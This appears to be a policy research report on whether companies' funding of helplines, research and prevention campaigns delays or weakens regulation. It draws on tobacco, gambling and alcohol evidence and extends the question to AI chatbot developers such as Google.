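# Industry Funding of Support Services as a Substitute for Regulation: Tobacco, Alcohol, Gambling and AI

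## Who pays for the harm a product does, and how payment could replace rules

In April 2026, Google's charitable arm promised $30 million over three years to crisis hotlines around the world, a month after a family sued Google over a death they blamed on its chatbot, Gemini. Tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies have long paid for helplines, treatment, education and research that deal with the harm their products do, and AI developers now pay for crisis lines, studies of chatbot harm and worker retraining. People disagree about how to interpret these payments. A payment may help people who need it, cover part of a cost the company has caused, or make legal limits on the product look unnecessary, and it can do all three at once.

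This report divides responses to a harmful product into harm-absorbing services and upstream rules. A harm-absorbing service deals with damage the product has already done. Examples include stop-smoking clinics, alcohol treatment units and gambling helplines. For AI, they include crisis lines for distressed chatbot users and retraining schemes for workers whose jobs software has taken over. An upstream rule is a legal limit on the product itself or on its design, price, marketing or availability, such as a cigarette tax or a limit on the hours when shops may sell alcohol. Britain caps the stake on online slots at £5 for players aged 25 and over and £2 for those aged 18 to 24, according to the trade publication InterGame. An example for AI is California's Companion Chatbot Law, which took effect in 2026. A companion chatbot is an AI system that a company builds, or a person uses, for ongoing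 personal or emotional conversation. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes a suit that invokes the law over a 13-year-old's exchanges with Gemini.

A helpline can help a gambler who has already lost the rent money, while a stake limit slows the losses of everyone who plays. Substitution here means that paying for services like helplines delays, weakens or prevents rules like stake limits. In *Corporate Political Activity*, public-health researchers Ulucanlar, Lauber and colleagues (2023) reviewed 35 studies of how the tobacco, alcohol, food and gambling industries influence policy. They use the term "policy substitution" more narrowly, for self-regulation and voluntary codes that companies adopt to prevent binding law. They classify company-funded services separately, as another part of a strategy of displacing public health.

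### Costs that fall on other people

The wider field is the study of the commercial determinants of health. *Defining and conceptualising the commercial determinants of health* (Gilmore, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) defines these as "the systems, practices and pathways through which commercial actors drive health and equity". The wording is deliberately neutral, to cover the good that companies do as well as the harm. *An overview of the commercial determinants of health* (Mialon, 2020) divides the subject into unhealthy products, the business and political practices that sell and protect them, and the global economic forces that make those practices possible.

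Much of the argument rests on the economic idea of an externality, a cost that falls on someone who had no say in it. If brewers don't pay to treat the liver disease that drinking causes, drinkers, families and taxpayers do, and beer sells for less than it costs society. Gilmore and colleagues cite an estimate that tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels account for 19 million deaths a year, about a third of all deaths.

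That count includes neither gambling nor AI, and researchers have only begun to apply the framework to digital products. *A Call for Broadening the Analysis of Corporate Political Activities* extends it to social media companies. In *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz (2026) apply it to AI with the example of two chatbots that give identical, correct medical advice, one of which also offers one-click booking with an affiliated clinic. The comparison with tobacco is inexact. Ulucanlar and colleagues note that alcohol and gambling companies insist their products differ from cigarettes because they cause harm only when people misuse them. AI developers can make the same argument with more reason, since a general-purpose chatbot has many uses unrelated to companionship or crisis.

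### Seven ways to pay

Money for harm can reach a service or a victim by several routes. They differ mainly in who has power over it.

| Way of paying | Who sets the amount | Who spends it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary gift | The company | The recipient, within the terms of the gift | The company |
| Industry charity | The companies that donate | The charity's trustees | The donors, by withholding money |
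| Negotiated agreement | Industry and government, by bargaining | Whoever the agreement names | Often either side |
| Court settlement | The parties to the case | The claimant, which may be a government | Neither side alone, once it binds |
| Statutory levy | Parliament or ministers | Public bodies, for a stated purpose | Parliament or ministers |
| General tax | Parliament | The government, for any purpose | Parliament; ministers can also cut the service and keep the tax |
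| Liability to victims | A judge or jury | The victim or the family | A higher court, or lawmakers who change the law |

Donations to an industry charity are voluntary, so the company can reduce, redirect or stop them. Under Britain's former voluntary system for gambling, some operators gave as little as £1 a year, according to STV News' *Levy on gambling companies to raise £100m to help tackle addiction*. A donor can also give up some of this control. *'Playing to extinction'* (Rintoul, McLaren and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Hong Kong Jockey Club, a betting operator and very large charitable donor, gave Cambridge University £4.2 million for a permanent professorship in global health. Because the post is endowed, the club can no longer threaten to withhold next year's salary.

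An intermediary is any charity, foundation or public body that stands between the company that pays and those who receive the money. When there is an intermediary, one party can decide how much is given and another how it is spent. GambleAware, a British charity, depended on voluntary donations from gambling companies, so the companies decided how much it received. The industry's regulator, a public body, decided which research the charity would fund and what questions that research would address. This account comes from the declaration of interests in *Assessing potential brief screening questions for use within different social care‐related contexts*, by Forward, Bramley and colleagues, several of whom had received money from the charity.

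Payers can sometimes choose where their money goes even when the law requires them to pay. Rintoul and colleagues describe two Australian examples. New South Wales requires clubs with more than A$1 million in gambling profits to put 0.4% of those profits into community grants, but the clubs themselves usually assess the applications. In Victoria, hotels pay an extra 8.33% tax on gambling-machine revenue into a trust run by the state treasury department. Social clubs avoid that tax if they show they have given as much to good causes, and they may count their own running costs. A 2019 study found that wages and other operating costs made up 82% of what the clubs claimed, while philanthropy made up 1.5%.

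A negotiated agreement can cover both payment and regulation. In 2010, 2014 and 2018, premiers of New South Wales signed memoranda with ClubsNSW, the clubs' lobby group, before state elections. The premiers promised to keep tax rates and existing gambling arrangements, including the grant scheme.

A statutory levy is a charge that the law imposes on an industry, with the proceeds reserved for a stated purpose. Britain has had one for gambling since April 2025. Online operators pay 1% of gross gambling yield, which is what they keep after paying out winnings. A commissioner decides which services and studies to buy with the money. The health service has been the commissioner for treatment in England since April 2026, according to NHS England's *Gambling Harms Treatment Programme*. General tax revenue isn't reserved this way, so a clinic has to compete with roads and schools for funding.

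Settlements and liability address harm that has already happened. The 1998 settlement between American states and the big cigarette makers sent money to state governments, which could spend it largely as they wished. In private suits, compensation goes to the families. In January 2026 Google and a companion-chatbot company settled several cases with families whose children had died by suicide or suffered psychological harm, and the filings contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). Such compensation does not fund services for future users, though the prospect of more suits gives a company a reason to change its product, which is partly what an upstream rule does. Money that a regulator obtains from a company can also lead to disputes over where it should go. *Gambling Commission makes final decision on where regulatory settlements should be spent* (Macedo, 2026) describes objections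 to a plan to send such money to the British government's central account.

### From payment to weaker rules

For a payment to displace a rule, several things have to happen in between, and any of them can fail.

For a payment to replace rules, lawmakers or the public have to notice it. Ulucanlar and colleagues treat corporate giving as reputation management, which in their model supports every other form of influence, and an unnoticed gift does little for a company's reputation. Those who notice the payment also have to believe that someone is handling the problem. They might conclude the opposite, since a company that pays for a crisis line partly admits that its customers may need one.

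Whether a service reassures people depends a good deal on how they understand the harm. Individual-responsibility framing attributes harm to the failings of a minority of users rather than to the product or its marketing. Ulucanlar and colleagues found this framing across the industries they studied, typically in references to "problem" drinkers and gamblers. If the trouble lies in a few people, treating them seems sufficient. Rintoul and colleagues add that the gambling industry's version, "responsible gambling", shames the people it describes and can keep them from seeking help, which also makes the service less effective.

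Recipients may also come to depend on the payer and keep quiet about the product. The payer doesn't have to ask for this, because a director who needs next year's grant can work out what might endanger it. Arrangements that could create this pressure are easy to find. *Safer esports for players, spectators, and bettors* discloses in its conflict-of-interest statement that the gambling company Szerencsejáték pays a Hungarian university to maintain a helpline for problem gamblers and has also funded research by one of the paper's authors. But the paper makes policy recommendations, so the money evidently had not kept the recipients out of policy debate. Dependence on a funder is a reason to check whether recipients have kept quiet, but it is not evidence that they have.

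Industry funding can shift research towards users and away from the product. Research capture means funders' influence on which questions researchers study, who studies them, what data they see or what they publish. The funding effect is narrower. It is the measured tendency of industry-funded studies to reach conclusions that favour the funder. Capture can happen without the funding effect. If funders paid for twenty honest trials of counselling and none of stake limits, a minister would have good evidence on counselling but no trial evidence on stake limits. *Gambling Disorder in the United Kingdom* proposed a 1% levy whose research money would go through a body such as the Medical Research Council, and never through an organisation that depends on the industry for its existence.

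Finally, for payment to replace rules, the rules must come later or be weaker than they would have been without it. This can happen even if some of the earlier steps fail. A lawmaker who thinks the problem is unsolved still wants witnesses and data, and will lack them if the charities are silent and the studies were never done. A scandal or a change of government may also bring the rule even if every earlier step holds.

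Companies also have more direct ways to resist a rule. Selin (2026), in *Corporate Political Strategies and Discursive Frames of the Gambling Industry*, coded 36 formal statements that industry bodies made on Finland's new gambling law. Their most common strategy was to propose alternative policies, mostly different regulation, such as letting gamblers set their own loss limits instead of imposing a legal cap. They raised non-regulatory initiatives, the category closest to funding a service, only occasionally. This suggests that funding services is a minor part of the formal case against a rule. But companies can be expected to argue about clauses when they comment on a bill, so the finding doesn't show what their donations do elsewhere.

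### The case for taking the money

People in trouble need services now, and governments have often failed to provide them. *Treatment provision for gambling disorder in Britain* counted one National Health Service clinic and a few scattered charities in 2016 for nearly half a million problem gamblers. When ministers decided to replace voluntary donations with a levy, their *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* of the new system still called the industry's past contributions "crucial". If a charity had refused the money on principle, many of its callers would have had nowhere else to go. A strict rule would not have removed the need either, because it does not help people whom the product has already harmed.

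Governments can also introduce payment and rules together, as Britain did when it included its levy and its online slot limits in the same set of reforms. Companies sometimes ask for rules themselves. One Finnish operator in Selin's study repeatedly urged the government to legislate a single national deposit limit across all games and all licensed operators. The request may have been self-interested, since the limit would also bind the operator's competitors, but it would protect gamblers either way.

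Critics of industry funding generally do not want companies to pay less. Gilmore and colleagues argue that businesses should meet the true cost of the harm they cause, but object to companies controlling the payments. They argue that multinationals reduce their tax bills, leave governments short of money, and then present as "gifts" some of what they should have paid in tax. This argument is about large corporations in general, so it cannot settle whether a given helpline is a bad bargain. But it weakens the defence that governments would not have paid for the service, since the companies' lower tax payments may be part of the reason.

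### Four questions, and why dates do not answer them

The same four questions can be put to a cigarette maker, a brewer, a bookmaker or an AI developer:

1. Who controls the money? This covers the amount, the choice of recipients and the power to end the payments.
2. What may the funded service say and do? A helpline that can publish which products its callers used, or campaign for a limit on them, is in a different position from one that can only take calls.
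3. What happened to research, in its questions, its access to data and its findings?
4. What happened to rules on the product, and when?

The timing of Google's hotline pledge does not show whether the company was reacting to the suit over the death of 36-year-old Jonathan Gavalas or following a plan already under way. The suit reached court on 4 March 2026 and the pledge followed on 7 April. *Google is putting a crisis hotline inside its Gemini AI chatbot* (Tolomia, 2026) mentions both. Hotlines were already part of Google's defence by then, as the company had said that Gemini repeatedly referred Gavalas to one (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old*). But the pledge announcement, *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026), also describes expanding an existing partnership with ReflexAI, which makes training tools for crisis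 organisations, so some of the work predates the pledge.

Later events do not settle the question either. In November 2026, Google, Meta and TikTok sued to block a California law meant to protect minors from social media addiction, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026). The lawsuit may be unrelated to Google's hotline funding that spring, though together they look like a pattern. The law concerns a different product, and the companies might well have sued without that funding.

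It is harder to establish that industry payments replaced regulation than that they were meant to. In 2010 the Productivity Commission, an Australian government advisory body, recommended that gambling machines run on a universal system through which players set binding loss limits. Fifteen years later no Australian government had introduced it across a state, and in New South Wales the clubs' grant scheme was still running. Rintoul and colleagues attribute the defeat of the main attempt at reform to a ClubsNSW campaign that threatened politicians in marginal seats. The grants may have won the clubs friends in those seats or made no difference, so the order of events does not show whether they substituted for regulation.

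Whether industry funding substitutes for regulation depends on how it affects what lawmakers do, whatever the funder's motive. Internal documents can reveal motive, as did the millions of papers that litigation forced tobacco companies to release in the 1990s. Showing an effect requires comparing what lawmakers did with what they would have done without the funding, using experiments or similar places that received none.

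## Experiments and records that test whether voluntary action weakens regulation

Researchers have tested several links between voluntary action and weaker rules, mostly in studies of environmental policy and American corporate giving. This research began with an economic theory of why a company might restrain itself before a law forces it to.

### A voluntary step just large enough

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) borrows the theory of how an established firm keeps a competitor out of its market. In the model, the potential entrant is the public, which must spend time and money organising to win a law. A firm can discourage that effort by restraining itself first, because people who already have most of what they want gain little from a campaign. Unlike the usual methods of deterring a competitor, this one makes the firm's opponent better off.

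Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public, and a campaign for it would cost 30 and be certain to succeed. Campaigning would leave the public with a net gain of 70. If the firm first takes a voluntary step worth 70, the law would add only 30, which is what the campaign costs, so the public would gain nothing by campaigning. Its net gain is 70 either way, but the voluntary step gives it 70 units of protection and no campaign bill instead of 100 units and a bill of 30. The firm avoids providing the last 30 units, which are often the most expensive.

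A smaller voluntary step can stop a campaign that is less certain to succeed. If the campaign would succeed only half the time, a step worth 40 is enough, because a half chance of gaining the remaining 60 is worth 30, which is no more than the campaign would cost. The public is better off in this case, because it gets a certain 40, while campaigning against a firm that had done nothing would have brought it 20 on average (half of 100, minus the cost of 30).

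Maxwell and colleagues likewise find conditions under which voluntary restraint leaves both sides better off, once the cost of the political fight is counted. So the absence of a law does not prove that the public lost, because replacing regulation with voluntary action can in principle benefit it.

This result assumes that people know what the voluntary step achieves, what the law would achieve and what a campaign costs, as they do in the example. If a step that looks worth 70 is really worth 20, they have given up 70 for 20. A helpline is easy to misjudge because a company can count the calls answered, but nobody can easily count the people who came to harm and never called. The result also assumes that the step lasts, and a company that can withdraw its money has less reason to keep paying once the campaign has ended.

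The example also keeps the cost of campaigning fixed at 30. Suppose a company's grants leave charities unwilling to testify and useful studies undone, so that the campaign now costs 60. A voluntary step worth 40 is then enough to stop even a campaign that was certain to win, and the public gets 40 instead of 70. Whether the bargain is fair therefore depends partly on whether the company offers real protection or makes protection harder to demand.

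Maxwell and colleagues also looked at data on toxic chemical releases. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that firms cut their releases in response. This supports the first half of the theory, that the threat of a law produces voluntary restraint, but it does not show that the restraint then prevented a law. Firms may also have other reasons to clean up. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, notes that pollution may be a symptom of inefficient production, in which case reducing it also saves money.

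*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later model by Egorov and Harstad, adds activists who can boycott the firm. Without a regulator, the option to self-regulate hurts the firm, because activists will keep up a costly boycott until it does so. When there is a regulator, the firm restrains itself to prevent a law, and activists boycott to make the law more likely. Voluntary action is useful as a defence only when regulation is a real possibility. If this theory is right, companies should become more generous when lawmakers are paying attention, though a company responding only to public concern would often do so at the same time.

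### Voters, activists and officials

The theory depends on people losing interest in a law once companies act. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018). Their experiments measured how voters, activists and government officials, who can all press for environmental rules, responded to voluntary environmental programmes by firms. Audubon, the American bird conservation society, helped with the study of activists.

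Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The result for officials is the most relevant to substitution because it suggests that the effect is not limited to people who don't follow policy closely. The effects were strongest when every company in an industry took part, so a firm that wants to forestall a law may have to persuade its competitors to join, and each of them would rather let the others pay. This also suggests that a pledge from one company should reassure people less than an industry-wide scheme.

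These experiments concerned companies that restrained their own conduct, whereas a company that funds a helpline may leave its product unchanged. If people notice this difference, a helpline should weaken support for a law less than a voluntary limit would. If they notice only that somebody is dealing with the problem, a helpline could weaken support just as much. The experiments do not show which is true, so they are indirect evidence about support services.

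Most of the related survey work is also about the environment or farming. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) used practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs to study how corporate action affects support for laws requiring those practices. It noted that scholars had generally not asked whether private schemes change what voters want, and named Malhotra and colleagues' work as a notable exception. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) surveyed 2,112 Swiss voters about firms accused of overstating their environmental efforts. Reactions to gambling or chatbots could differ, because the victims are easier to identify and some are children.

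### A mild remedy next to a costly one

Six experiments published in 2019 come closer to the choice between a service and a rule. They compared support for a carbon tax of $40 a ton with support for a "nudge", a policy that steers people without forbidding anything. The nudge would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. In the early experiments, participants imagined they were policymakers, and some could choose only whether to adopt the tax, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the later ones, participants imagined the same role, but everyone decided on both policies, in varying order. Two of the experiments also covered retirement saving, where the costly policy was an expansion of Social Security and the nudge was automatic enrolment in a savings plan.

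| Comparison | Participants | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge available, or after it | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, first test | 201 | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| Same test repeated | 401 | 72% | 63% | No |
| Repeated, with the tax's costs stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% | No |
| Costs stressed, new sample | 402 | 45% | 26% | Yes |
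| Costs stressed, with an unrelated savings nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% | No |
| Carbon tax, order varied | 409 | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| Social Security, order varied | 401 | 59% | 41% | Yes |
| Carbon tax, policy school alumni | 321 | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| Social Security, policy school alumni | 320 | 64% | 54% | No |
| Carbon tax, final test | 379 | 70% | 60% | No |

Support for the tax fell in all nine comparisons with a related nudge, by between 8 and 19 percentage points. Four of the nine drops, including the one in the direct repeat of the first test, were not statistically significant. The overall pattern is therefore more convincing than any single result, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The unrelated nudge made no difference, which counts against the idea that people simply dislike adopting two policies at once. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

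The alumni are the group most like real decision-makers. About 54% of them had held a job that involved public policy, and support for the costly policy also fell among those who had. However, only 641 of the 4,455 alumni contacted completed the survey, and the other participants were online workers earning 50 cents for about five minutes. All the decisions were hypothetical, so no one had to face a lobbyist or defend a vote.

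Either of two pieces of information removed the effect in the final test. When participants learned how little the nudge would do for total emissions, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of those who considered the nudge without that information. When they learned instead that revenue from the tax could reduce other taxes, 73% supported it. Support for the nudge hardly changed. People could see that the nudge was insufficient and still support it, which fits the economic model's assumption about information. The equivalent for a helpline would be to publish how many of the harmed people it reaches. The experiments did not test such a statement, and they involved a government policy rather than a company's gift.

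### Donations that follow committee seats

*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) uses tax records to examine whether corporate foundations' giving follows political power, as campaign donations do. It covers 324 charitable foundations tied to large American companies from 1998 to 2014. The average foundation gave away nearly $6 million a year.

The main difficulty is that a company and a politician may favour the same charities for reasons unrelated to influence. Bank of America has many employees in New York and gives to charities there. New York's representatives often want seats on the committee that oversees banks, because banking matters to their voters. Donations and committee seats would then be correlated even if the bank was not seeking influence.

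Bertrand and colleagues dealt with this by following changes over time. For each company, they identified the issues on which it spent most on lobbying, then counted how many of those issues fell to committees on which a district's representative sat. They compared each foundation's giving in a district with its giving there in other years, which removes the effect of lasting ties such as a head office. They also controlled for changes that affected all foundations giving to a district in a given two-year Congress, and for changes in a foundation's giving everywhere. This let them test whether a company gives more in a district when the district's representative gains power over that company's business in particular.

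Charitable giving rises only slightly, by about 0.04%, when the number of relevant issues rises by 1%. Donations from the company's political action committee, a fund that gives to election candidates, rise by about 0.64%. Both kinds of giving also fall in a representative's final term and recover as the successor gains seniority, a pattern that a lasting preference for the district would not produce.

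A separate test used politicians' financial disclosures. Nonprofits with a declared link to a member of Congress, often a seat on the board, received gifts from an average of 5.15 of the foundations, compared with 0.08 for nonprofits without one. The gap was still 4.6 after adjusting for size, location and field of work. Linked charities may simply be better known, but Bertrand and colleagues also found that a foundation was more likely to give to the same charity when the linked politician sat on committees that the foundation's parent company lobbied. In 2010, for example, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to a charity named after Joe Baca, a congressman who sat on the House Financial Services Committee while Walmart was lobbying over credit card fees.

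To estimate how much corporate charity is political, the researchers assumed that campaign donations are entirely political and that a committee seat makes both kinds of giving more useful by the same proportion. If charity were also entirely political, it would respond to a seat as strongly as campaign donations do. It responds about one-sixteenth as strongly (0.040 divided by 0.637), so they estimated that 6.3% of charity is political. If a seat raises the value of campaign donations twice as much as that of charity, the estimate doubles to 12.6%.

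If 6.3% of all corporate giving in 2014 was politically motivated, the total would be about $1.13 billion, roughly 2.5 times what political action committees gave to candidates in a year. That total is less certain than the finding about foundations, because foundations accounted for only $5.5 billion of the nearly $18 billion in corporate giving, and companies do not have to name the recipients of their direct gifts. The estimate also leaves about 94% of corporate charity without this kind of political explanation, so it gives no reason to assume that a particular donation is lobbying.

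Donations to education and human services charities responded most strongly to committee seats, while the result for health charities was not statistically significant. Addiction treatment would most naturally count as health, so the evidence is weaker for some of the services at issue here than for corporate charity as a whole. The study shows money moving towards politicians who matter to the donor, but it did not measure what the companies received in return, so it does not show that those politicians then weakened a rule.

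### Charities that comment on proposed rules

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched foundation grants to the comments that companies and nonprofits filed on proposed US federal regulations between 2003 and 2016. Agencies usually invite such comments before making a regulation final. Officials may give extra weight to a charity that agrees with a company because they assume the two reached their views independently.

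Bertrand and colleagues found that nonprofits became more likely to comment on the same rules as a corporate donor shortly after receiving a grant from it. When both commented, the nonprofit's text was more similar to the donor's than other nonprofits' comments were. When recent grant recipients had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was also closer to the donor's comments. They conclude that companies use grants strategically to draw favourable comments from the charities they fund.

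The most obvious alternative explanation is that companies fund charities that already agree with them. The timing of the first pattern is evidence against this, because a permanent agreement would not explain why a nonprofit becomes more active soon after a grant. Comparing comments on the same rule also helps, because differences in subject can't then be mistaken for differences in opinion. Neither comparison fully rules out a change that leads to both the grant and the comments. For example, a company might start funding a charity because the charity has just taken up an issue the company cares about, and the charity would have commented without the money.

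In these records, recipients of donor money spoke more rather than keeping quiet, and what they said resembled the donor's position. A charity's willingness to take part in policy debate is therefore weak evidence of its independence. To judge that independence, officials would need to know who funds the charity and compare its position with those of similar charities without that funding.

The third pattern measures how closely an agency's discussion resembles a company's comments. Even this does not show that the rules became weaker, because an agency can discuss a company's argument at length before rejecting it.

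## Tobacco: company-funded research, youth campaigns and the 1998 settlement

Grant and lobbying records show where a company's money went, but seldom why. Tobacco is the main exception, because lawsuits have put more than 14 million of the industry's internal documents into a public archive. McDaniel, Lown and Malone (2017), in *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, used that archive to trace how Philip Morris came to offer help with quitting, and other researchers have used it to study the industry's science. Critics invoke this history when they compare technology companies to tobacco companies. Bero, in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, points out that most other industries have never had to open their files. Tobacco may therefore look worse than other industries partly because outsiders can see more of what it did.

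### The Council for Tobacco Research

By the early 1950s, published studies had linked smoking with lung cancer. John W. Hill, the head of a powerful public relations company, convinced the heads of the biggest American cigarette makers that they would do better to support science than to shun it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In 1954 the cigarette makers founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research. They said publicly that it would fund independent research into whether smoking caused lung cancer. But according to papers from Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, they set it up for public relations, to persuade people that nobody had proved smoking was dangerous, Bero reports.

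The council paid for research in two ways. Ordinary grants went through a Scientific Advisory Board of respected researchers. Harmon McAllister, the council's last scientific director, described the process in *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, written testimony for the companies in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Board members rated each application and advised the scientific director, who decided which grants to fund and how much to give. McAllister had never worked for a tobacco company. The testimony also covers board members from the government's National Cancer Institute and council-funded publications that linked smoking with disease or addiction.

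"Special projects" bypassed the board, and from 1966 the companies' lawyers became directly responsible for many of the council's funding decisions. They chose projects, helped to design them and spread the results. According to Bero, the council spent at least $14.6 million on special projects between 1972 and 1991. One was an $855,000 project to measure people's exposure to secondhand smoke, listed in a document reproduced in Frontline's *Act III, Scene 3*. In its proposed findings for a later lawsuit, the Department of Justice (2003) said that the companies' managers were involved too, and described how each of six cigarette makers and one parent company approved the lawyers' recommendations.

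Lawyers were useful partly because legal privilege can keep a client's communications from an opponent. In 1986 Brown & Williamson's corporate counsel advised that its affiliate, British American Tobacco, should stop producing information in countries such as Canada and Germany that would help people suing the company. Research could also supply witnesses. Ernest Pepples, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote in 1978 that special projects were meant to find "scientists and medical doctors who might serve as industry witnesses" in court or before legislators. In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, a lobby group, described the industry's strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". His memo, which SourceWatch quotes from a court opinion, listed encouraging scientific research as part of that strategy.

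According to SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects*, plaintiffs in one suit, *Haines*, presented evidence that the industry had moved research likely to show that smoking was harmful out of the council's public programme and into special projects. The trial judge held that privilege did not protect the relevant documents, because of the exception for communications that further a crime or fraud. An appeals court later set that order aside and removed the judge from the case. In the government's own suit, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) ruled that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers in most of the areas the government had alleged. An appeals court largely upheld the ruling in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

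McAllister's account of careful peer review is compatible with all of this. A board can choose projects on their merits while lawyers run a separate programme under the same name, and the board's reputation then helps the lawyers' projects.

The Center for Indoor Air Research, which three American cigarette makers founded in 1988, had the same structure. From 1989 to 1993 it gave $11.2 million to projects reviewed by a scientific board and $4.0 million to projects reviewed only by its directors, all tobacco executives. About 70% of the projects the scientists reviewed dealt with indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke, while almost two-thirds of those the executives reviewed dealt with second-hand smoke. Most of these second-hand smoke projects measured how much smoke people breathed in rather than how it affected them, and such data could support the industry's claim that exposure was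 too low to matter. A congressional subcommittee found that data had been altered and fabricated in one study the center funded, which had concluded that good ventilation could cope with moderate smoking. But research capture did not depend on fraud, because the center could spend most of its money on sound work on other pollutants and still leave the health effects of second-hand smoke unstudied.

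In 1994 the federal workplace safety agency proposed an indoor air standard that would have restricted smoking at work. Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, trace the 16 Cities Study of smoke exposure to the industry's plan to block any such standard, and report that the cigarette maker RJ Reynolds originated the study and kept substantial control of it. The study combined workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that did not, which made exposure at work look low compared with exposure at home. Barnes and colleagues estimate from the same data that smoke-free workplaces would have halved the total exposure of people who lived with smokers. The agency withdrew its proposal in 2001, citing the many states, cities and employers that had by then restricted smoking themselves. The study may therefore have contributed to the withdrawal without deciding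 it.

### Authors' ties and their conclusions

Policymakers often rely on review articles, which summarise many studies. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors rated each review's quality without knowing who had written it or what the researchers expected to find. The assessors and one of the researchers then classified the reviews' conclusions. Barnes and Bero counted an author as tied to the tobacco industry if the author was known to have received its money or taken part in activities it sponsored.

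| Authors of the review | Found passive smoking harmful | Found it not harmful | Share finding no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to the tobacco industry (31 reviews) | 2 | 29 | 94% |
| No known tie (75 reviews) | 65 | 10 | 13% |

Authors with industry ties concluded "not harmful" in 29 reviews and found harm in two, while other authors did so in 10 and 65. Tied authors were therefore about seven times as likely to find no harm (94% against 13%), and the ratio of the odds was about 94. After adjustment for quality, peer review, topic and year of publication, the odds ratio was 88.4. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 16.4 to 476.5, because only two reviews by tied authors found harm. None of the other factors predicted the conclusion, so an official who checked a review's methods or looked for peer review would have had little warning of which way it leaned.

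This is a very large funding effect, but it does not show that money changed anyone's mind, because the companies could have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger. Either way, officials reading the reviews face more articles finding no harm than they would have without the industry's support.

The documents record at least one change of mind, in a review of sudden infant death syndrome commissioned by Philip Morris. The first draft treated smoke exposure after birth as an independent risk, but the author revised it to question that risk after comments from the company's executives and consultants, according to *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review*. The conclusion moved towards the funder's position even though the author had the final say over the text. The usual defence of accepting tobacco money is that academics keep that final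 say and the right to publish.

The pattern has carried over to e-cigarettes. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications, in which 95.1% of studies without financial conflicts of interest found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of those that tobacco companies had funded. "Potential harm" is a low standard that e-cigarettes could meet even if they are much safer than cigarettes, so the gap partly reflects what each group of researchers chose to test for.

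Some eminent scientists saw nothing wrong with tobacco money. In the 1990s Philip Morris agreed to give $15 million a year for 15 years to the Molecular Sciences Institute, a new laboratory in California devoted to basic biology. Sydney Brenner, a leading molecular biologist involved in the institute, told Science, in *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*, that the gift had no strings attached and called the institute "free-standing" and "independent". That may well have been true, since a laboratory studying basic biology would rarely reach a conclusion about cigarettes and the company had little reason to interfere. The benefit to the company would be greater credibility. Bero notes that when Philip Morris weighed research applications, it considered whether a project would provide this benefit.

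### "Think. Don't Smoke" and "truth"

In 1998 Philip Morris created a Youth Smoking Prevention department with a budget of $100 million a year and put Carolyn Levy, a former senior vice president of marketing and sales, in charge. States were suing the company at the time, and Congress was considering a bill that would have raised tobacco taxes, restricted advertising and fined companies if youth smoking did not fall far enough. In an internal assessment quoted by McDaniel and colleagues, Philip Morris warned that smoking by minors would "continue to drive tobacco marketing restrictions and bans" and said it intended to do much more to help young smokers quit.

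The department's best-known product was "Think. Don't Smoke", a national television campaign. Its main rival, "truth", began in Florida in 1998 and went national in 2000 under the American Legacy Foundation, created by the November 1998 settlement between the states and the companies. The truth advertisements attacked the tobacco companies for deceiving people, while Philip Morris's advertisements told teenagers to make the right choice. *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents* notes that the company's advertisements left out the health consequences of smoking, and that companies judged such campaigns by media coverage and their effect on corporate image, never by whether fewer young people smoked.

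*Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly and colleagues, 2002) used two national telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds, one before the national truth campaign began and one ten months into it. Teenagers who had seen truth advertisements held stronger anti-tobacco attitudes. Those who had seen Philip Morris's advertisements generally did not, and they were more open to smoking. A weakness of this design is that it relies on what teenagers remember, and those already curious about cigarettes might pay more attention to an advertisement about them, whatever its effect.

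*The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) reduced this problem by following the same young people over time. Those who recalled the truth campaign were less likely to start smoking. Those who recalled the company's "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign became more likely to say they intended to smoke soon, but they did not start at a significantly higher rate. The evidence that the company's campaign backfired is therefore weaker than the evidence that it failed to help.

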